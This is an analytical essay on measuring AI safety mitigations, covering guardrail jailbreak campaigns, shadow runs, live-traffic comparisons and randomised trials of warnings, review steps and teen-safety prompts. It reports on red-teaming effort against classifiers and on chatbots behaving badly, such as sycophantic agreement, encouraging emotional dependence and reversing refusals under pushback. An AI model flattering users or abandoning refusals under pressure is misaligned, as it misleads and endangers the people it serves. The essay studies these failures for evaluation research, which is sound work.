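The fall in compute is large and convincing. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that its guardrails added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the oldest system in the table adds about the same amount, the newest adds less than 1%.

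The evidence for greater resistance is weaker. Even if the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break per attempt, there would be about a 15% chance that the newest accounted for at most one of the fourteen vulnerabilities found in the two. The guardrails also protected three different Claude models across the four campaigns. Before testing the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how well the system resists attack.

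A result like this holds only for the stated amount of testing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no technique that got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected system would give. The paid testers had found no such technique for the previous version either, but expert testers outside the bounty programme broke that version with universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across most of the forbidden questions in a subject. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so.

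The discovery rate also differs from the residual rate for the public, because a technique that may take one person 30 hours to find, as happened with the newest system, takes only minutes for anyone who reads about it afterwards. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer therefore keeps testers working after launch and has them watch social media and black markets for new techniques.

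The time needed also varies by risk category. The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but its Frontier AI Trends Report describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models, released six months apart, for biological misuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute says one model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. An operator who saw only the five-hour figure would badly overestimate the model's protection in those other categories.

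### Running a guardrail in the shadows

Attack tests reveal little about ordinary users. In a shadow run, a guardrail reads live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. The experimenter can then compare results with the guardrail on and off for the same messages, as with stored answers.

Anthropic ran its newest guardrails this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They would have refused 0.05% of queries. The first stage sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the more expensive second stage. That share largely determines the running cost, and a test on invented prompts could not have measured it.

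Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported earlier in *Constitutional Classifiers*, but the two figures have different denominators. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals over a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations), each of which can contain many queries. In their own table, which is a better guide, the newest system refuses less live traffic than the oldest but more than either of the two in between.

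Someone has to read the flagged queries to work out the false refusal rate, because some of the flags are presumably correct. Since so little of the traffic is likely to be about weapons, 0.05% is close to an upper limit on false refusals. But a few users may receive a large share of them. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their first-stage detector alone, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did. A biology student could therefore be refused far more often than the average user.

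A shadow run shows what the guardrail flags, but the experimenter has to grade a sample of the remaining traffic to estimate what it misses. The run also can't show how people would respond to a live guardrail. Attackers have no reason to adapt to a guardrail that never stops them, and because it refuses nothing, users don't rephrase, give up or go elsewhere as they would after a refusal. After the first flag, the recorded conversation may continue in a way that a live guardrail would have prevented, so later flags in the same conversation are harder to interpret.

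### Comparing live traffic before and after a change

The obvious test of a live mitigation is to compare harm rates before and after its launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from live traffic for an update to ChatGPT's default model. The harm measured is an answer that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations. OpenAI also had software and clinicians score the new model's answers to difficult cases. The table shows the reduction in unsatisfactory answers by each measure; the middle column is calculated from OpenAI's compliance scores.

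| Subject | Live traffic (estimate) | Difficult cases, scored by software | Difficult cases, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures point the same way, which is good evidence of improvement. The size of the improvement varies, as expected, because the first two columns compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also chose difficult cases that were likely to produce bad answers, so those cases don't represent normal use. The live figures are the most relevant to the residual rate, but OpenAI gives only relative reductions for them, not the rates themselves.

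The live figures also cover more than one change. OpenAI deployed the model update on 3 October 2025 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). It had already started testing a system that switches sensitive conversations to other models, according to a statement from the head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) quoted on 28 September. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It links the 65% reduction for self-harm to the "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. Readers can use the combined figure to judge whether ChatGPT's answers improved, but another developer can't tell from it which change to copy.

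A change in who uses a chatbot can make it appear safer without any mitigation. Suppose a chatbot answers badly in 10% of severe conversations about self-harm and 2% of mild ones, and the two types are equally common, so the overall rate is 6%. A widely reported death then prompts many people to ask general questions about suicide, and mild conversations rise to 80% of the total. The overall rate falls to 3.6%, a reduction of 40%, although the chatbot is no safer for anyone. A news event that brought in more people in crisis would raise the overall rate and could hide a real improvement.

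Rare harms are also harder to measure because the experimenter first has to find the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag about 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If an engineer halves the false alarms between the two measurements, messages from people in distress will make up a much larger share of those flagged, and the rate of bad answers to flagged messages may rise for that reason alone. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change.

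Experimenters can remove some of these distortions. One way is to take a fixed sample of stored conversations, have the old and new versions each write the next answer, and grade both sets in the same way. This holds the users constant, although it can't show how the conversations would have continued. (OpenAI's announcement does not explain whether its live estimates come from such a comparison or from two periods of traffic.) Another is to follow a similar group of users who don't get the mitigation:

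estimated effect = (change in the group with the mitigation) − (change in the group without it)

If bad answers fall from 6% to 3% in one country after a launch and from 6% to 5% in another without it, the estimated effect of the launch is a fall of two percentage points. This assumes that bad answers would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the launch, which a local news event could easily make false. The assumption is much safer if users are randomly assigned to get the launched version or not.

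*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports newer figures from OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases rather than from live traffic. It describes training ChatGPT to notice danger that emerges gradually, and using short notes to carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. In long conversations, "safe-response performance" improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% and 52% respectively on the model that was then the default. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A relative improvement of 50% could be a rise in safe answers from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters of the unsafe ones, or from 20% to 30%, which removes an eighth. OpenAI also checked whether the notes made answers worse for ordinary users, and found no meaningful preference between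 answers written with and without them.

### Which part did the work

Critics of whole-system tests object that the result doesn't identify which part of the system is responsible. If Anthropic's newest system resists attack mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses more on its own, the guardrails will seem more effective than they are, and a developer who adds them to another model will get less protection than expected.

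Defenders of whole-system testing reply that experimenters can remove one part at a time, as Sohail and Haider plan to do, and see how much the residual rate rises. But skilled attackers change their approach when a part is removed, so each removal needs a new round of testing. A system with seven parts would need eight rounds, one for the full system and one for each removal. If each round took 1,736 hours, as Anthropic's did, the total would be almost 14,000 hours.

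Reusing stored attacks takes far fewer resources than running a new attack test. Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attack tests, with every combination set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Together, the detector that reads the model's internal activity and a separate classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose each classifier's weight using the same exchanges they scored, which inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. No attacker could adapt to the new combinations, so the comparison covers only the parts and does not replace a new attack test of the whole system.

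If the guardrails only block messages and don't alter answers, operators can save even more work by logging each guardrail's decision on every message. They can then calculate what the system would have let through without any one guardrail.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that testing everything together is sometimes impractical. If the developer keeps banning testers' accounts, for example, the testers spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have lost one, and adding a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. The total time is accurate only if the two tasks don't affect each other, but an attacker who has lost three accounts may well work more slowly and cautiously on the fourth.

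Removing parts one at a time can also mislead when two of them do the same job. If two guardrails catch the same requests, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both look unnecessary. An operator who then removed both would lose all the protection they provided.

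## The case for randomised experiments with people

In bench tests and whole-system tests, somebody grades what the chatbot wrote. A disclaimer doesn't change what the chatbot writes, so the measured harm rate will be the same with or without one, however well it protects readers. Many researchers in human-computer interaction and medicine therefore want experiments that randomly assign people to get a mitigation or not, then record what those people do.

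The case for randomised experiments with people is strong because many harms happen only when somebody acts on an answer. For example, an Air Canada customer misled by the airline's chatbot would have lost nothing if they had checked the fare rules first. A good answer can also fail to help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 people without medical training worked on ten medical scenarios. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose an appropriate next step in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would. Testing the models alone would have missed this gap. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old,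 and only another trial could show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Doubting, checking, finding the error and acting

Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots that users reasonably take to speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. They separate four outcomes that other researchers often treat as one: whether a user doubts an answer, tries to check it against another source, finds the error, and changes what they do. All 18 studies in the review's table examine whether users change what they do, which the field calls reliance. Only six examine checking, and two examine doubt.

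The distinction matters because an effect can shrink at every step. For a wrong answer,

share who avoid the error = share who doubt × share of doubters who check × share of checkers who find the error × share of finders who act on it

Suppose 20% of readers doubt a wrong answer, half of them check it, half of those find the error, and 80% of those change their plans. Only 4% avoid the harm. A warning that doubles the share of doubters to 40%, and changes nothing else, raises this to 8%. A link to the relevant rule that raises both middle shares from 50% to 80% raises it to about 10% without making anyone more doubtful. (Some people also reject an answer without checking it, which the formula ignores.)

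With effects of this size, a trial can easily reach the wrong conclusion. By the usual formula, about 80 people per arm are enough to detect doubt rising from 20% to 40%, but detecting the resulting change in behaviour takes about 550 per arm. A trial with 100 people per arm would probably find that the warning only raised awareness, even though the warning had doubled the number of people who avoided the error.

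Experimenters can directly observe how people check a chatbot's answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, copying and switches to other windows. Participants who let more of the false information into their work tended to paste whole sections and skip the instructions at the start. Some hesitated and tried to check the answer by asking the chatbot that had given it, then accepted the false information anyway. The study identified behaviours that accompany mistakes, but it did not compare mitigations, so it can't show how to change those behaviours.

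### Trials of warnings and citations

The evidence that disclaimers work was already poor when Stanley and Lettie compiled LILAC. Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings still have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one randomised trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice.

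A warning can also reduce reliance without improving people's judgement. In a trial by Bo and colleagues, 400 people got a language model's advice on logic questions and estimating quantities from pictures. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the experiment. But the measures generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after choosing badly.

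A trial of a warning should include correct chatbot answers as well as wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trust in chatbots was associated with better results when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse results when it was wrong. A warning that lowers trust in all answers will therefore probably prevent some errors and cause others. The share of correct answers that people reject is the human counterpart of the false refusal rate and belongs in the same column of the table.

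The largest recent trial concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had been in a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as a dispute about excluding someone. Each person discussed their own dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat that said the chatbot was AI, warned that it might agree with users who were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being. The analysis covers 2,610 people.

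The two specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and their wish to return to it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The table shows the effects on the two outcomes closest to the harm, also in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A useful label would lower the first outcome and raise the second.

| Label | Belief that one was in the right | Intention to repair the relationship |
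|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus the harm this does | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of the six effects is statistically significant, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection. They had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth detecting and planned for 700 people per arm. The standard formula for comparing two averages, n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², gives a similar number, 697, for d = 0.15. But the intervals clearly exclude a benefit of that size for only two of the six effects, both on the intention to repair. The effects of the specific warnings on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) are also not much smaller than their effects on perceived objectivity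 (−0.11 for both). The trial is therefore good evidence that these labels do little, but weaker evidence that they change people's opinion of the chatbot without changing its influence.

Telling people that a chatbot is AI is unlikely to help, because they already know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) divided about 1,500 people among three arms. Of those who saw no label, 98% correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. In another arm, participants read beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and it persuaded them less. So a warning can work if it gives people new information that is relevant to how they should interpret the chatbot's answers.

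That experiment also shows why analysts should keep everyone in the arm they were assigned to. Only 79% of the people who got the statement about persuasion remembered it. Dropping the rest would leave the more attentive participants in that arm and make the statement look more effective than it would be for an operator, whose users also overlook things. Memory is also an unreliable way to tell who saw a label, because 30% of the people who saw none remembered seeing one.

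Measures that make checking easier have done better than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite a large preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or when its explanations were visibly inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the studies don't test it. In another experiment they review, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people spot its errors in three kinds of task.

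These trials provide very little evidence about individual risk categories. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content, so their review can't show whether citations help more with medical answers than with legal ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which did vary the content, participants saw an example conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a right or wrong answer and either no indicator or one of five labels for confidence or sources. But they only rated their impressions of the chatbot, including how much they trusted it, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

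Field studies come closer to ordinary use but are usually small. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension in which a second language model reads each exchange and flags 14 types of problem, such as overconfidence and leaked personal details. After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 participants reported being more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. With so few participants, only a very large change would have been discernible.

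### Testing a review step

Human review changes the text that users receive, but its effect depends on how the reviewer reads, so an experiment on it also needs people. In the best design, the experimenter prepares two versions of each draft, one correct and one with a single planted error, such as a wrong dose, another patient's name or a missing instruction to seek urgent help. Each reviewer gets one version of each draft at random. The experimenter then counts how many planted errors the reviewers catch in each category, and how many correct drafts they make worse.

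Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error before review, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and i the share of correct drafts into which they introduce one. Then

error rate after review = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)i

Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports a 2024 study in which 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients would have been unsafe if sent unedited. If reviewers caught 60% of such errors and introduced errors into 2% of the good drafts, review would cut the error rate from 7% to about 4.7%. With a better model that erred in only 1% of drafts, the same reviewers would raise the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%, and an operator who counted only the errors caught would not notice the increase.

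Planting errors also saves a lot of work. At a natural rate of 7%, a hundred drafts contain about seven unsafe ones, spread over several categories, and someone has to find them all before calculating what share the reviewers caught. But the number of planted errors may affect how carefully people read. A reviewer who finds something wrong in every third draft will probably look harder than one who finds an error once a week. It's better to give many reviewers a few errors each, and to intercept the drafts afterwards so that no planted error reaches a patient.

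Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were image ratings, not chatbot answers, but there is little reason to assume that people who review fluent text would not be misled too.

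Controlled studies of clinicians reviewing drafts for patients are uncommon. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, ran one with nine eye surgeons at two branches of an Indian hospital. They took 144 common questions about cataract surgery from an existing patient chatbot. Three different surgeons answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and one told the model how to change its draft. Every surgeon used all three methods, answering 16 questions with each. Two surgeons from another group then rated each of the 432 answers for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without being told which method had produced it.

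| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft changed by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in which the surgeon changed the draft | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average length, in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Answers based on drafts did significantly better on all three ratings. The surgeons caught some errors, including a draft that wrongly assured patients that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye and another that told them to fast for six hours when two would be enough. They also left in some questionable advice. One surgeon kept a recommendation to wait a week before washing one's hair because it was "not completely wrong", although he tells his own patients to wait two. Review also introduced new problems. In five cases the model carried out an instruction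 incorrectly, for example by deleting the wrong sentence, though the surgeons could see the changes highlighted and correct them. Nine of the directly edited answers contained clumsy or ungrammatical phrasing.

The study shows that surgeons with drafts produced better-rated answers than surgeons without them. It can't show how much the review step contributed, because nobody rated the drafts before review. In the direct-editing arm, surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged, so the ratings there mostly measure GPT-4o's unedited answers. Sharma and colleagues counted 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, but they couldn't calculate the share of errors caught because they didn't know how many the drafts contained. Rating the unreviewed drafts alongside the other answers would have shown how much review contributed, and planting a known number of errors would have let them measure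 the share that surgeons caught.

Hiding the source of an answer is also difficult. The drafted answers were nearly four times as long as the handwritten ones, so the raters could probably guess which were which. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which health professionals recognised GPT's messages 73% of the time but also mistook half of the doctors' own messages for GPT's.

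Records from real clinics can't replace such experiments, because clinicians choose which drafts to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated checker to 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians apparently avoid the worse drafts. Failures to escalate a patient's care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts, but with only 132 used drafts, that amounts to one or two messages. Omissions should still be a separate category when experimenters plant errors in drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice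 what isn't there.

### Randomising people who use the chatbot

An operator can also run a trial on its own live users, and must first decide what to randomise. Assigning each message separately to "warning on" or "warning off" produces a lot of data quickly, but somebody who reads a warning on Monday may remember it on Tuesday, when the answer has none. The two arms then become more alike, and the warning looks less effective than it is. Harms such as emotional dependence build up over many conversations, so they can't be attributed to a single message. Randomising by user and keeping each person in the same arm throughout is usually better.

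Randomised experiments with people need larger samples because one person's messages resemble each other, just as reworded prompts do. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the same correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. The 2,300 answers per arm needed to detect a fall from 2% to 1% become about 6,700, from roughly 335 users. Collecting more messages from the same people helps very little, since 20 messages from one user provide as much information as about seven independent ones, and 100 provide as much as about nine.

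Sometimes the experimenter should randomise the professional rather than the patient or customer. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, did this in 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. They tested a tool in which a language model checks the human's work, instead of the usual reverse. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the others it ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could count the ones those clinicians would have seen. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians between January and April 2025.

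Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated 5,666 of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Clustering matters here too, because each clinician accounts for about 53 of the rated visits. If visits to the same clinician had a correlation of 0.05, the 5,666 visits would provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones.

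In the first month of the Nairobi trial, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved than their colleagues in shadow mode. The gap widened after Penda arranged coaching by peers and told each clinician how they compared with others. No test on stored notes could have detected this change. The measured effect comes from the tool and the campaign together, so another hospital that installed the software without the coaching should expect a smaller effect.

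If an operator intends to give everyone a mitigation eventually, it can stage the rollout and randomise the order. For example, a lottery might decide the order in which ten regional offices get a new review step, with two offices added every fortnight. The experimenter compares offices with and without the review step in the same week, so a news event that changes what people ask about affects both groups. The trial is easier to defend because every office eventually gets the mitigation, but the comparison gets weaker as fewer offices remain without it.

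Some mitigations distort an experiment's result if they are on for some users and off for others at the same time. Suppose a small team reviews a chatbot's risky answers. If half the users are exempt, the reviewers have twice as long for each remaining answer and will probably do better than they would at full load. The operator can instead turn review on for everyone on some days and off for everyone on others, in random order. The day is then the unit of analysis, so 40 days provide 40 observations however many messages arrive.

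Alternating periods work badly if an effect outlasts the period. During the Nairobi trial, the share of visits that triggered an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they had learned to avoid the errors. Had Penda switched the tool on and off each week, the clinicians would have applied what they learned during the "off" weeks too, and the effect would have looked smaller. For the same reason, researchers can't use alternating days to study a harm that takes months to develop.

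### Harms too rare to count

The gravest harms are also the rarest, and here trials with people run into arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a serious injury in 1 user in 10,000 and a mitigation halves that rate. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.00005, the usual formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.00005) / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000 users per arm

The result would depend on about 70 injured people, 47 in one arm and 23 or 24 in the other. Pairing can reduce the sample needed in experiments on prompts, but not here, because nobody can use the chatbot for the first time both with and without the mitigation. Only the largest operators could run such a trial, and they would still have to find out who was injured.

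Most trials therefore measure an earlier and more common sign of the harm, known in medicine as a surrogate outcome. If 5% of users send messages that suggest growing dependence, about 900 users per arm are enough to detect a halving of that rate. But a mitigation may reduce the sign without reducing the harm. A reminder to take a break could halve the number of very long sessions without preventing any injuries, if casual users stop while the few people in real trouble dismiss it and carry on.

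Korom and colleagues measured both kinds of outcome. Errors fell, but when the clinics telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not significant. The trial was too small to settle whether the surrogate tracked the outcome that patients care about. If the true rates were 4.3% and 3.8%, detecting the difference would take about 24,000 patients per arm, roughly three times as many as answered, even before allowing for clustering.

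Researchers can test a surrogate only by measuring it and the harm together, preferably for several mitigations, to see whether the mitigations that reduce the surrogate most also reduce the harm most. On present evidence, trust in a chatbot would be a poor surrogate. If Ibrahim and colleagues had measured only trust, they would have reported that specific warnings work.

### Leaving people unprotected

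Critics object that a trial withholds protection from people who may need it. In the trial of 470,000 users per arm, if the mitigation works, about 23 people in the unprotected arm will suffer a serious injury that it would have prevented. Shadow mode can be worse, because the software may detect that a particular person is in danger and do nothing.

Defenders of trials reply that nobody had the mitigation before the experiment and nobody knows whether it helps. Launching it for everyone is also an experiment on users, but without a comparison group that could reveal a mistake. This is a good argument for trials of warnings and review steps, which might do nothing or make things worse. It is much less convincing for a filter that has already sharply reduced dangerous answers in bench tests, because the remaining doubt is about how much it helps.

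Consent and oversight help when the stakes are modest. The people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial agreed to take part, and learned afterwards that the chatbot had been instructed to take their side. In Nairobi, an ethics committee and the health ministry approved the study, Penda reviewed any case in which a patient came to harm, and clinicians in both arms made every final decision. The committee required no consent from patients beyond the clinics' general form, partly because they received the same care as they would have in the rollout.

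A trial can avoid an unprotected arm by comparing two active mitigations. But two good filters differ less from each other than either does from no filter, so the trial has to be much larger. If one filter leaves a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.8%, telling them apart takes about 35,000 independent answers per arm, compared with 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The result also doesn't show how much either filter reduces harm.

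Another safeguard is a stopping rule. An independent committee checks the results at times fixed in advance and ends the trial if one arm is clearly doing worse. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference, and five checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the risk of that mistake to about 14%, so committees normally apply stricter thresholds early on. Stopping rules work well for common harms but badly for the rarest. Halfway through the trial of 470,000 users per arm, the committee would expect about 24 injuries in one arm and 12 in the other, which typically isn't enough of a difference to stop the trial.

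For the most serious harms, such as suicide, researchers can use simulated users, which are language models that play people in distress. This puts no one at risk, but a simulated user can't believe an answer or be harmed by acting on it, so researchers can still only grade the text of the chatbot's answers.

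## Does a mitigation change only the harm it is aimed at?

An experimenter testing a filter for self-harm content can measure only its effect on that content, or can also measure its effect on every other risk category. The first option takes much less work, since ten categories need ten times as many prompts as one. Evaluators who test a whole system against attack often measure only the targeted harm because they start from one stated threat. A trial with people can follow only a few outcomes before it becomes too expensive.

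A narrow test can be sound if it covers the most obvious way the mitigation could backfire. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained a language model to stop abandoning its answers when a user disagreed. On true/false questions, the share of answers it flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%. A model that never changed its answers would score even better on this measure, even if those answers were wrong, so they also measured accuracy under pressure, which rose from 80% to 93%. Neither measure tests whether the training made the model more likely to leak private data or repeat stereotypes. Whether researchers need to check for such side effects depends on how common they are.

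### One prompt, 22 criteria

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how one mitigation affected many harms. The mitigation was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. It stated that the user was 13 to 17 years old and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and professionals, explain that it was not human, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, refuse harmful requests, and direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency help.

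Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios. In one, a 16-year-old has nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them and wants to know whether this is post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers expanded the scenarios into 983 variants, which differ in how much the teenager discloses, whether they accept an offer of help, and how they react to a refusal from the chatbot. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with each of 18 chatbots. This produced 32,555 conversations, about half with the teen-aware prompt and half with no added prompt. A second language model graded each conversation as a pass, a partial pass or a failure on each of the 22 safety criteria that applied. The researchers had compared this second model with clinicians on 30 conversations.

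With the prompt, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Each of the 18 chatbots failed less often in all three broad areas of risk. Results on individual criteria varied much more. In the table, the rates without the prompt for the first two areas are calculated from the published counts.

| Area or type of failure | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Acute harm and safeguarding (14 criteria) | 37.1% | 24.5% |
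| Medical and therapeutic boundaries (6 criteria) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| AI identity and relational safety (2 criteria) | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Entering a romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding badly to recent self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

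The prompt did not make the chatbot safer for suicidal teenagers who only hint at their state of mind, though an operator who saw only the overall figure might assume it did. The overall figure also depends heavily on how often each criterion came up. Emotional dependence accounts for 18% of ratings with the prompt, whereas indirect suicide risk accounts for about 5% of those without it. If the two relational criteria are excluded, failures fell from 41.3% to 27.4%, a drop of 14 percentage points instead of 18.

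Mock and colleagues suggest that the prompt was better at stopping behaviour it explicitly discouraged than at helping chatbots recognise a risk. A chatbot has to notice a hint to respond to it, but it can follow an instruction to avoid romance without detecting anything subtle. Records of nine chatbots' reasoning support their suggestion. When a teenager's opening message contained a worrying detail, the chatbots often mentioned it in their reasoning without treating it as a danger. Even when they noticed a risk, their replies failed 58% of the time if they hadn't planned everything the situation required, compared with 14% if they had. Some of that gap may exist because the risks were easier to handle in some conversations.

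The grading scale exaggerates the contrast between emotional dependence and indirect suicide risk. Most of the former failures on emotional dependence became partial passes, which rose from 42% to 67%, while full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%. The criterion for indirect suicide risk has no partial grade, so a chatbot that started doing half of what clinicians wanted would still fail. If partial passes on emotional dependence also counted as failures, the failure rate would fall from 96% to 82%. The prompt would still have helped more with dependence than with indirect suicide risk, but by 14 points instead of 39.

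The prompt's effect also depended on what the teenager did. When teenagers turned down outside help, the failure rate for emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt and 1.6 with it. But when they pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set, the failure rate for mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and 9.9 with it, so the prompt apparently gave little protection against pushback.

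### When the prompt affects which cases count

That last comparison has a flaw. A teenager can push back against a limit only after the chatbot has set one, so the researchers ran each conversation to that point, copied it, and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. Within one arm, this is an excellent comparison, because everything before the reply is identical. Between arms it is much weaker, because the prompt's instructions to refuse harmful requests and suggest outside help influence which conversations reach the point of comparison, a problem statisticians call selection after treatment.

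The share of refusals that the chatbot reverses under pressure can make a good mitigation look bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 teenagers ask for something the chatbot should refuse. Without the prompt, it refuses the 400 clearest requests and later gives in on 40 of them. With the prompt, it refuses 800. It again gives in on 40 of the clearest 400, and on 120 of the others, which are harder to judge. The share of refusals reversed has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the number of teenagers who get harmful help has fallen from 640 to 360.

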